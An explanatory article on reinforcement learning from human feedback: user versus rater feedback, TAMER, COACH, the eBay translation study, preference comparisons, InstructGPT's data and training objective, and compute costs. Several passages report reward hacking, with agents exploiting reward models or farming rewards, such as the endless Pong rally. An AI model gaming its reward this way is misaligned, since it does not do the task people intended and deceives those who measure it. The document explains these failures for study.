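# User feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what it does to training cost

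## What user feedback, reward and fine-tuning mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula, fixed in advance, that scores the system's performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as replacing this formula with an objective that people define and keep refining while the system learns. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. It is now best known as one of the steps that turn a raw language model into a chatbot.

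### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a short word or part of a longer one, and 100 tokens of English are roughly 75 words. To produce an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

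In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of computer code this way, but it does not reliably learn to do what someone asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, pointed out that predicting web text and following instructions are different objectives. One example, chosen to illustrate the point, is a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories. GPT-3's response is a reasonable guess about a web page, where one writing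 exercise often follows another.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a much smaller body of data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good responses to sample prompts (the text a user gives the model), and training makes the tokens of those responses more probable, much as pretraining does with web text. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT. Because SFT works by imitation, somebody has to be able to write a good answer first, and the training data include no examples marked as bad.

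### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's updates to ChatGPT in these terms and says the reward combines many signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

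The difficulty is deciding where the score should come from. In a board game, the rules determine it, but nobody knows how to write a formula that scores an email for tact. A bad formula can be worse than none, because training reinforces whatever earns points. Kaufmann and colleagues mention game-playing systems that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal. Raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

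People can often recognise a good answer even when they cannot write down what makes it good. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a core intuition behind the method is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. But a training run needs scores for more answers than people could read, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on a sample of human judgements. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number predicting how people would judge that answer.

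Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from rankings, in which raters ordered between four and nine answers to the same prompt by quality. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. They collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts, then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts without human judgments. The reward model alone scored the answers, proximal policy optimization (PPO) updated the policy, and a deduction from the score, known as the KL penalty, kept the policy from moving too far from its starting point. Human judgments influenced the policy in this stage only through the reward model's predictions, and the policy could exploit errors in those predictions.

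### Users and raters

A user is someone who uses a product for their own purposes and may leave feedback. A rater is someone a company pays to judge answers by written guidelines. Many papers call raters "labelers" or "annotators". The difference matters because early chatbots mostly did not learn from users pressing a thumb button, although many people think chatbots learn this way.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on feedback from about 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors had passed a screening test, followed detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Users mostly contributed the prompts, which they submitted while trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website. The contractors then had to work out what each user had wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors could get this wrong because they were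 not the ones who had asked. Any two contractors gave the same verdict about 73 percent of the time.

Some recent systems have been trained partly on user feedback. OpenAI added thumb ratings to the rewards for one ChatGPT update in April 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on the heart emojis that people attach to answers from the Meta AI chatbot. Each press affected the chatbot only indirectly, as one row in the reward model's dataset of a million examples. Meta then trained the policy on the reward model's scores together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. For other systems, it is often hard to know how ratings are used. Lambert notes that some applications use such data for training and others only to compare models.

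Han and colleagues argue that a company serving millions of people should learn from them, because experts following guidelines may not share their priorities. This is a fair criticism of raters, but users can favor the wrong response. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found users in public chat logs praising models for answering requests that the models should have refused. *WildReward* (2026), which describes a reward model built from chat logs, reports that users often respond badly to a correct refusal, which a rater following guidelines can mark as right.

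### One email and six kinds of feedback

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a 50-word email. The chatbot produces 120 words. The user presses thumbs-down and writes "too long".

The thumbs-down alone records only that this user disliked this answer. A developer cannot tell from it whether the problem was the length, the tone or a wrong date. The comment gives the reason, which would hold for anyone because the request specified a length. If the user had not mentioned 50 words, "too long" might be a matter of taste, and a model trained on it would write shorter emails for people who like long ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) describes this problem in complaints from real conversations, such as one in which a user asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards says that it should be vegan. A language model used to sort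 the complaints classified just under half as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

The same researchers measured how much it helps to explain what is wrong with an answer. They planted errors in good answers to hard questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and asked two models to repair them. Qwen3-8B, a small model, fixed 49 percent of the errors with no feedback, 60 percent when told only that something was wrong, 66 percent when the feedback named the problem, and 81 percent when it also included the fix. The larger Gemini 3 Flash had less room to improve. It fixed 86 percent with no feedback, and 90, 93 and 96 percent with the same three kinds of feedback. Neither model was trained on the feedback, so the results show how much usable information it contained, not how much training on it would improve a model.

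A rater would instead see two drafts of the email side by side. If one has 120 words and the other 200, the rater picks the first, and training then favours an email that still ignores the request. Lambert warns that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown. Comparisons also don't record how strongly the rater prefers an answer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) illustrates this with a calculation. Type A answers are always worth 1 to the rater. Type B answers are worth 10 in 40 percent of cases, and in the other 60 percent the rater overlooks their merit and values them at 0. Type B averages 4, but A wins six comparisons out of ten, so a policy trained on the comparisons learns to produce A.

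| Kind of feedback | In the email example | What the trainer learns | What the trainer still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb rating | Thumbs-down on the 120-word draft | This user disliked this answer | The reason, and what the user would have liked instead |
| Reaction | A heart on a draft that came out well | The answer pleased the user | Whether it was correct; what a missing heart means |
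| Comparison | A rater prefers 120 words to 200 | Which of two answers is better | By how much, why, and whether either is good |
| Written comment | "Too long" | The reason, sometimes the remedy | How to turn the words into a score; whether other users would agree |
| Follow-up message | "Cut it to 50 words" | What the user wants next | Whether the first answer failed or the user's wishes changed |
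| Behaviour | The user trims the draft and sends it, or leaves | What the user did with the answer | The motive, since people leave after success and after failure |

Users rarely volunteer explicit feedback, and the implicit feedback they give is hard to interpret. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers left a thumb rating on about 0.6 percent of turns in their conversations, and their wording showed satisfaction or annoyance in about 8 percent. Hearts are rarer still, at roughly one in a thousand messages in Meta's chatbot. Han and colleagues observed that people often use them to end a chat warmly, so a heart is weak evidence of the quality of an email.

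Follow-up messages and behaviour are plentiful but need interpreting. Liu and colleagues separate four kinds of complaint, in which the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and corrects it, or asks for something that was missing. Much of what users do fits none of these. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a model to read user reactions and tells it not to treat silence, sarcasm or thanks for the effort as clear verdicts. Even a clear verdict can be mistaken. Nam and colleagues concede that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer that they do not understand, or happy with one that is subtly wrong.

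A few judgements don't need a person. For example, a program can count the words in an email and reward any draft that keeps to a 50-word limit. Human feedback is needed for judgements that a program cannot make, such as whether the recipient will take offence.

### Two kinds of cost

The first cost is human judgement, which developers measure in number of judgements, hours of raters' time or money. Lambert puts a serious effort at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and treats a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. The form of the feedback affects the price. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, reports that raters take about three times as long to write feedback as to state a preference. Users aren't paid for thumb ratings, but a developer needs a product with many users to collect enough ratings, and then has to deal with the noise in them.

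The second cost is computing, which is commonly measured in two units. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations done in one day at 10^15 operations per second, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives as 10^15 × 24 × 3,600 = 8.64 × 10^19. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which most developers train language models, running for one hour. Meta's run with heart reactions used 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips for one to two days, or about 6,100 to 12,300 GPU-hours.

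Converting between petaflop/s-days and GPU-hours requires the speed the chips actually reached. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second needs 60 hours for one petaflop/s-day. If poor software halves its speed, the same work takes 120 GPU-hours. Operation counts are therefore better for comparing methods, while GPU-hours more closely reflect the cost of training.

Two rules of thumb give the number of operations from the size of the model. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2 operations per parameter. Training also has to work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much again. The total is

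- about 2 × N operations for each token generated, and
- about 6 × N operations for each token of training,

where N is the number of parameters. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens. The second rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 operations, which is about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. Ouyang and colleagues cite 3,640.

Both rules are approximate. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, counts only the parameters that are active for a given token, which matters for designs that use only part of the model at a time. The rules also omit the computation that relates each token to earlier ones. This matters little for short texts, but by the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the omitted computation equals the computation the rules count once the text's length in tokens is 12 times the model's width, which is the number of values the model holds for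 each token at each layer. For a width of 8,000, that is 96,000 tokens.

The email is far below that limit, at 120 words or about 160 tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 2.2 trillion operations to write it and 6.7 trillion to train on it once, so one petaflop/s-day is enough to train on about 13 million such emails. Supervised fine-tuning needs only the training operations, because a person has already written the email. Training by reward needs both, plus the reward model's pass over the text, because the policy has to write each email before the reward model can score it.

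## From single ratings to paid comparisons, 2008–2022

The first programs that learned from people's approval used single ratings, much like the thumb ratings in today's chatbots. A person watched a program act and pressed a button for good or bad. Over the next decade researchers found that these ratings depend heavily on the circumstances in which people give them. By 2022 OpenAI was training its models on comparisons from paid raters instead.

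### Training a program with two keys

The obvious way to use a rating is as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) describes two earlier systems that did this. Cobot, a program in the text-based online world LambdaMOO, took its rewards from the people it interacted with there. Thomaz and Breazeal let a person reward a program in a simple simulated world and added the person's rewards to those from the task itself.

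Ordinary reinforcement learning is designed to maximise the sum of future rewards, usually giving less weight to distant ones, so it has to work out which earlier actions led to a reward. Knox and Stone thought this unnecessary when a person gives the ratings, because an attentive trainer already considers where an action will lead before approving of it. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), builds a model that predicts how the trainer would rate each possible action, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

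If the model predicts a rating of 0.4 for a move in the puzzle game Tetris and the trainer presses the "good" key, worth 1, the error is 0.6. The program adjusts the model by a small multiple of that error, which raises its predictions for similar moves. If the trainer presses nothing, the program leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left the room.

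Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) describes experiments in which nine people trained Tetris programs using two keys on a keyboard. None were experts in the method, and at least a quarter could not program. Their instructions allowed about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real session. By the third game, the programs cleared about 66 lines on average. One of the self-taught programs in the comparison cleared 5 lines at that point and needed 120 games to reach 50. Another reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games, far more than any human-trained program. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the program any further.

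In Tetris, people had time to rate every move. In Mountain Car, where a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, the program acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can react. Knox and Stone therefore spread each rating evenly over the two or three actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. It is similarly hard to tell what a thumb rating on a long chatbot answer refers to, because the user may have reacted to one sentence out of thirty.

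### The same step, praised and punished

Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as a program improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. Participants rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

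The dog was not really learning. In the first two rounds, one group watched a "bad" dog walk straight through the green squares, another watched an "alright" dog take a detour, and a third watched a "good" dog take the shortest permitted path. In the third round, every dog took the detour. People who had watched the bad dog gave the dog's first step in that round an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from the alright dog's group and −10.8 from the good dog's group. The last two groups did not differ significantly from each other, but both differed from the first.

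MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles a quantity that reinforcement learning already uses, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in situation s and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the total expected from behaving as usual from the start. The advantage of the action is Q(s, a) − V(s). If the route through the green squares is worth 2, the detour 5 and the best path 8, then the detour has an advantage of 3 for the bad dog, which usually crosses the green squares, and −3 for the good dog, which usually takes the best path. Its advantage is 0 for the alright dog, which always takes the detour. The participants were harsher than the formula, since they punished the alright dog for repeating itself.

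MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each rating as an estimate of the advantage. A positive rating makes the recent action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, without any model of the trainer. This also avoids a problem with adding up ratings as ordinary rewards, where a program praised for every step towards a goal can collect more reward by circling back and repeating the steps than by reaching the goal. They cite earlier research that found such loops.

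The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It learned five behaviours, including following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that combined several skills. In a test that showed why, the trainer rewarded the TAMER robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and later rewarded it just once for staying. The single reward was smaller than the model's prediction, so the model lowered its estimate and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to use the algorithm well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to Minecraft, where the program learned directly from the pixels on the screen.

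If chatbot users behave like the dog trainers, a thumbs-up partly means that an answer was better than the user had come to expect. An answer that pleased people one year might then get a thumbs-down the next, so ratings from different periods would not be on the same scale.

### Stars and searches on eBay

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used ratings from ordinary eBay shoppers who, unlike the trainers in the experiments above, did not know they were teaching anything. eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish, and a shopper who hovered over a translated title could see the original and rate the translation from one to five stars. The researchers had about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had five stars.

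The stars carried little information about the translations. Three bilingual raters rescored 1,000 of the titles, and their scores did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). The raters also agreed only weakly with one another, so the task was hard. Three other raters were shown the shoppers' ratings and agreed with 42.3 percent of them, mostly high ones. Shoppers gave the title for one packet of bean seeds a single star, while the raters gave it 4.66. Kreutzer and colleagues could not tell whether a shopper was judging the translation, the photo, the product or the whole purchase.

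Their second signal came from searches. A shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English to find products, and then translated the product titles back into Spanish. When the shopper clicked on a title, the system stored it with the query. The researchers assumed that a good translation would use the shopper's words. If someone searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title containing "bicicleta" but not "candado", the title scored 0.5 because it had one of the two words. After removing cases where the query translation or the search had probably gone wrong, they had 164,065 records, more than twice the number of titles with stars.

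They trained the translation system offline on these logs. The table shows how many of the shoppers' query words appeared in the translated titles, and the system's BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Training | BLEU | Query words in the title |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.4 | 46% |
| Stars used directly as rewards | 28.2 | not reported |
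| The same, with the stars shuffled at random | 28.2 | not reported |
| All rated titles treated as correct, whatever their stars | 34.5 | 63% |
| Only five-star titles treated as correct | 34.4 | not reported |
| All clicked titles treated as correct | 34.4 | 63% |
| Clicked titles, with a reward for matching query words | 34.5 | 68% |

Real star ratings worked no better than shuffled ones. The large jump in BLEU came from training on product titles, which the starting system had never seen, and that training required no user feedback. The search signal helped modestly, adding about five percentage points to the share of query words but only 0.1 to BLEU. BLEU is the more independent check, because the share of query words is close to what the system was rewarded for.

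Kreutzer and colleagues also ran into reward hacking. Their system had to keep imitating the logged titles while it trained on query words, or it would have learned to output only the query words. In another experiment, they trained a model to predict the star ratings and used its predictions as rewards. The predicted ratings went up, but BLEU did not improve beyond the noise, because the model overrated seriously flawed translations.

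### Why comparisons replaced scores

A year before the eBay study, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind moved away from single ratings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train programs that needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Nobody could rate that much behaviour, so they trained a reward model, as TAMER had done, and used it to score most of the practice.

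They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. A rater scoring a simulated robot's walk out of ten must remember what a six looked like an hour ago, which isn't necessary when comparing two walks side by side. Comparisons also partly protect against the problem that MacGlashan and colleagues found in the same year, since a rater who has grown stricter will probably be stricter with both walks.

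Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The program practised, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to increase the predicted reward.
2. The system cut pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from this practice and showed them to a rater. The rater chose the better clip, called them equal or said that they could not be compared.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, and its new predictions went back to the first process.

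The reward model gives each clip a total score, R₁ for the first and R₂ for the second. The predicted chance that a rater prefers the first clip is

P(first clip preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Chess ratings follow the same principle. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious.

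Comparisons helped raters more clearly than they helped training. To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the rater with a program that knew the true scores. On simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On Atari games, neither form of feedback was consistently better. The researchers noticed while building the system that people compare more consistently than they score, but they did not run a controlled test of this.

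The method needed few human judgements. With 700 comparisons, programs nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks without seeing the true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. In Qbert, the program failed to get past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the ordinary algorithm because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

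Raters typically took three to five seconds per comparison. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated costs of $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage and $25 for a day of computing. Because the two costs were already close, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of judgements further.

People had to keep supplying comparisons while the program learned. When the researchers collected all of them at the start, the reward model had no information about behaviour that appeared later. In the table-tennis game Pong, one program trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

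### InstructGPT: collecting the data

In 2019, OpenAI researchers applied the procedure to continuing text in a given style, and in 2020 they applied it to writing summaries. In 2022, InstructGPT extended it to almost anything a customer might ask, with raters judging written answers instead of short clips.

Ouyang and colleagues first needed suitable prompts. Few people sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, since it did not follow them well. The roughly 40 contractors therefore wrote prompts themselves, inventing some freely and modelling others on the uses that customers had described when they applied for access. OpenAI trained a first version on this material and released it for testing in early 2021. Customers could try it on a web page called the Playground, where OpenAI warned them that it might train on their prompts. Those prompts supplied most of the data for the later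 stages.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by raters | Sent by customers | What raters added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Customers thus influenced which prompts the model was trained on, and raters decided what counted as a good answer. The researchers limited each customer to about 200 prompts, removed near-duplicates and filtered out personal information. They excluded prompts from finished products built on OpenAI's models because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground.

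In the first stage, GPT-3 learned to imitate the raters' answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained the models they used in comparisons for 16 passes through the data. After the first pass, the models became worse at predicting answers they had not seen, which is normally a reason to stop, but the researchers continued because raters preferred the results of longer training. The models that went on to reinforcement learning had only two passes, with some of GPT-3's original pretraining text mixed in.

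In the second stage, a rater saw four to nine answers to the same prompt. The rater gave each one an overall score from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked them all. Only the rankings went into the comparison data for the reward model. Ranking four answers produces 6 comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so the 33,207 prompts would yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped ties.

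These comparisons overlap heavily, though. If a rater misreads the prompt while ranking nine answers, all 36 can be wrong. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model was trained on the same answer up to eight times in a single pass and began to memorise the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The model then processed each of the nine answers only once, instead of running separately on each of the 36 pairs, and it predicted new judgements better.

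### Turning rankings into scores

The reward model was a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and a last layer that output a single number instead of predicting tokens. The researchers used it to train policies of every size, including the one with 175 billion parameters. A reward model of that size might have predicted judgements a little better, but its training was less stable and it would have made the next stage much more expensive.

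For each pair of answers, training reduces the following quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

- x is the prompt.
- y_w is the answer that the rater preferred (w for "win"), and y_l is the other one (l for "lose").
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
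- log is the natural logarithm.

The term inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability, since dividing the top and bottom of the earlier fraction by e^R₁ gives σ(R₁ − R₂). The full formula averages the loss over all the pairs in a ranking.

In the previous section's email example, the rater preferred a 120-word draft to a 200-word one. If the reward model gives the shorter draft 1.5 and the longer one 0.5, the difference is 1. σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73 percent chance that a rater will choose the shorter draft, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the difference would be −1, the predicted chance of the rater's actual choice would be 27 percent, and the loss would be 1.31. The gradient, which raises the shorter draft's score and lowers the longer one's, would then be about 2.7 times as large as in the first case. A model that gives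 both drafts the same score has a loss of 0.69.

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 produce the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point afterwards by shifting all the scores so that the answers raters wrote averaged 0. A positive score therefore means that the reward model scored an answer higher than the average for the raters' answers.

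### Training the policy against the scores

In the third stage, each policy, whatever its size, wrote 256,000 answers for the reward model to score, or about eight for every prompt.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then updated the policy. Another model with 6 billion parameters, the value function, predicted the reward, and PPO made answers more likely if they did better than predicted and less likely if they did worse. The gap between actual and predicted reward is the advantage, which MacGlashan and colleagues had found in people's ratings, except that here a model supplied the prediction. PPO also limited the size of each update. Once a token's probability had changed by 20 percent in the rewarded direction, the algorithm stopped pushing it further.

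Because a policy trained on the score alone could exploit the reward model's errors, the score is only one of three terms in the objective:

objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(x′) ]

- φ stands for the policy's parameters, which this stage adjusts.
- E means an average. The first is over customers' prompts and the policy's answers to them, and the second is over passages of pretraining text.
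- r_θ(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. Its parameters, θ, stay fixed.
- π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the policy in training gives to answer y after prompt x.
- π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the supervised model gave to the same answer before this stage began.
- β, set to 0.02, controls the strength of the KL penalty.
- x′ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and π_RL(x′) is the probability that the policy gives to it.
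- γ, set to 27.8, controls how much the pretraining text counts.

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the policy writes an answer of 100 tokens that scores 1.5, and each token is 1.5 times as probable as it was under the supervised model. The logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.405, so the whole answer has a log ratio of 40.5 and a penalty of 0.02 × 40.5 = 0.81. That leaves a net reward of 0.69. An answer that scores only 1.0 but is as probable as before has no penalty, so its net reward is higher, at 1.0. The policy can still move far from the supervised model if its scores rise by more than the penalty.

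The third term counters a side effect of PPO, which on its own left the models worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. On the reading comprehension test SQuAD 2.0, the largest model's score fell from 64.3 to 43.7 when it had no worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". In tests on their smallest model, even a KL penalty 100 times as strong did not fix the problem. Training on pretraining text during PPO worked better, and brought the largest model back to 59.9. The name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained with all three terms. Raters preferred their answers to GPT-3's, and this training took a small fraction of the computing used for GPT-3.

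### How well the scores matched the raters

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, hired through the same companies but without the screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Random guessing would produce 50 percent agreement.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned the preferences of particular raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6 percent of choices by the raters left out. The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned applied across the whole team.

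The accuracy of about 70 percent should be judged against a limit well below 100, because raters often disagreed and each comparison usually had only one rater, to save money. If all pairs were equally hard, 73 percent agreement between raters would mean that each rater picked the more popular answer about 84 percent of the time. A model that always picked the more popular answer would then match individual raters' choices only about 84 percent of the time. With a mixture of easy and hard pairs, the limit would be lower still.

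The raters were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they followed guidelines that OpenAI's researchers wrote and revised. The researchers told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so they judged the models by a somewhat different standard from the one the models had learned.

The guidelines could also affect the model's style. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest InstructGPT model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the size and weight of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from their instruction to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Raters may therefore have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model then passed that preference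 on to the policy.

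## Evidence that people prefer smaller tuned models, 2020–2026

The idea that feedback training can make up for a model's smaller size rests mainly on two OpenAI experiments with paid raters. In 2020, a small model trained on comparisons wrote better summaries than a model ten times as large that had only imitated examples. In 2022, raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The small model did not beat a large one with the same feedback training in either experiment.

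### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, or about 36 words. Reddit users often end a long post with their own short summary, and the researchers kept 123,169 posts that had one. About two thirds were about relationships.

The supervised models, which ranged from 1.3B to 13B parameters, learned to imitate the users' summaries. The feedback models, at 1.3B and 6.7B, started as supervised models and were then trained much as OpenAI later trained InstructGPT. OpenAI collected about 64,000 comparisons from raters it hired through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge and paid by the hour. Before comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what they understood from each one without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it.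 Raters agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time.

Raters preferred the 1.3B feedback model's summaries to the users' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the supervised model ten times its size. Neither percentage comes from comparing the two models directly. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the small model's odds of 61 to 39 (1.56) and the large model's odds of 43 to 57 (0.75) imply that raters would prefer the small model's summaries in about 67 percent of direct comparisons. The 6.7B feedback model did better than the 1.3B one, so size still helped after feedback training.

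Some of the feedback models' advantage came from writing longer summaries. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted raters' choices from which models had written the summaries and how the lengths compared, then used it to estimate win rates at equal lengths. This lowered the feedback models' win rates by about five percentage points and left the 6.7B model at about 65 percent. Length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7B feedback model and the supervised model of the same size.

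The 6.7B reward model was more biased toward long summaries than human judges were. When a person improved a summary by making it shorter, the model rated the improved version higher about 65 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for human judges. When the improvement made the summary longer, both rated it higher about 89 percent of the time.

The small model also did well on material it had not trained on. Raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7, and the 1.3B feedback model averaged 4.86, compared with 4.41 for the 6.7B model that had imitated Reddit summaries and 4.60 for an untuned 6.7B model. A 6.7B model trained on news summaries averaged 5.40. Length complicates this comparison too, because the small feedback model wrote 166 characters on average, while the two larger models it beat wrote 127 and 142.

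A more serious limitation is that the two methods received unequal human effort. The supervised models imitated whatever summaries Reddit users had written, while the feedback models were trained on thousands of hours of careful rating. In a fairer test, the same raters would have spent those hours writing excellent summaries for a supervised model to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this but say that such a test would have cost too much. Their experiment therefore shows that a small model can gain a great deal from expert attention, but not how much of the gain came from using comparisons.

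### InstructGPT: 1.3 billion parameters against 175 billion

Ouyang and colleagues tested a much larger difference in size. They had raters judge answers from models of several sizes to prompts from customers whose requests were not in the training data. Raters preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT model's answers to those of the 175B GPT-3.

People still preferred the smaller tuned model when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt, which is text containing worked examples placed before each request. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team used the one the reward model scored highest. This made the comparison reasonably fair, although a team with more time might have found a better prompt.

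The size of the small model's lead is harder to determine. The paper's main chart shows how often people preferred each model's answers to those of a 175B model with supervised fine-tuning only, which the researchers chose as a baseline because it ranked near the middle. A score of 50 percent means that a model is about as good as that baseline. The chart doesn't compare the 1.3B model directly with GPT-3. The 1.3B model's result appears only as a point on the chart, and the percentages given in the text are all for 175B models.

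| 175B model | 175B opponent | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning | 73.4 ± 2% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN tasks | 78 ± 4% |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 tuned on the T0 tasks | 79 ± 4% |

The 85 percent win rate compares two models with the same number of parameters, so it measures how much the whole training procedure improved GPT-3 without a change in size. People commonly misquote it as the 1.3B model's win rate over GPT-3.

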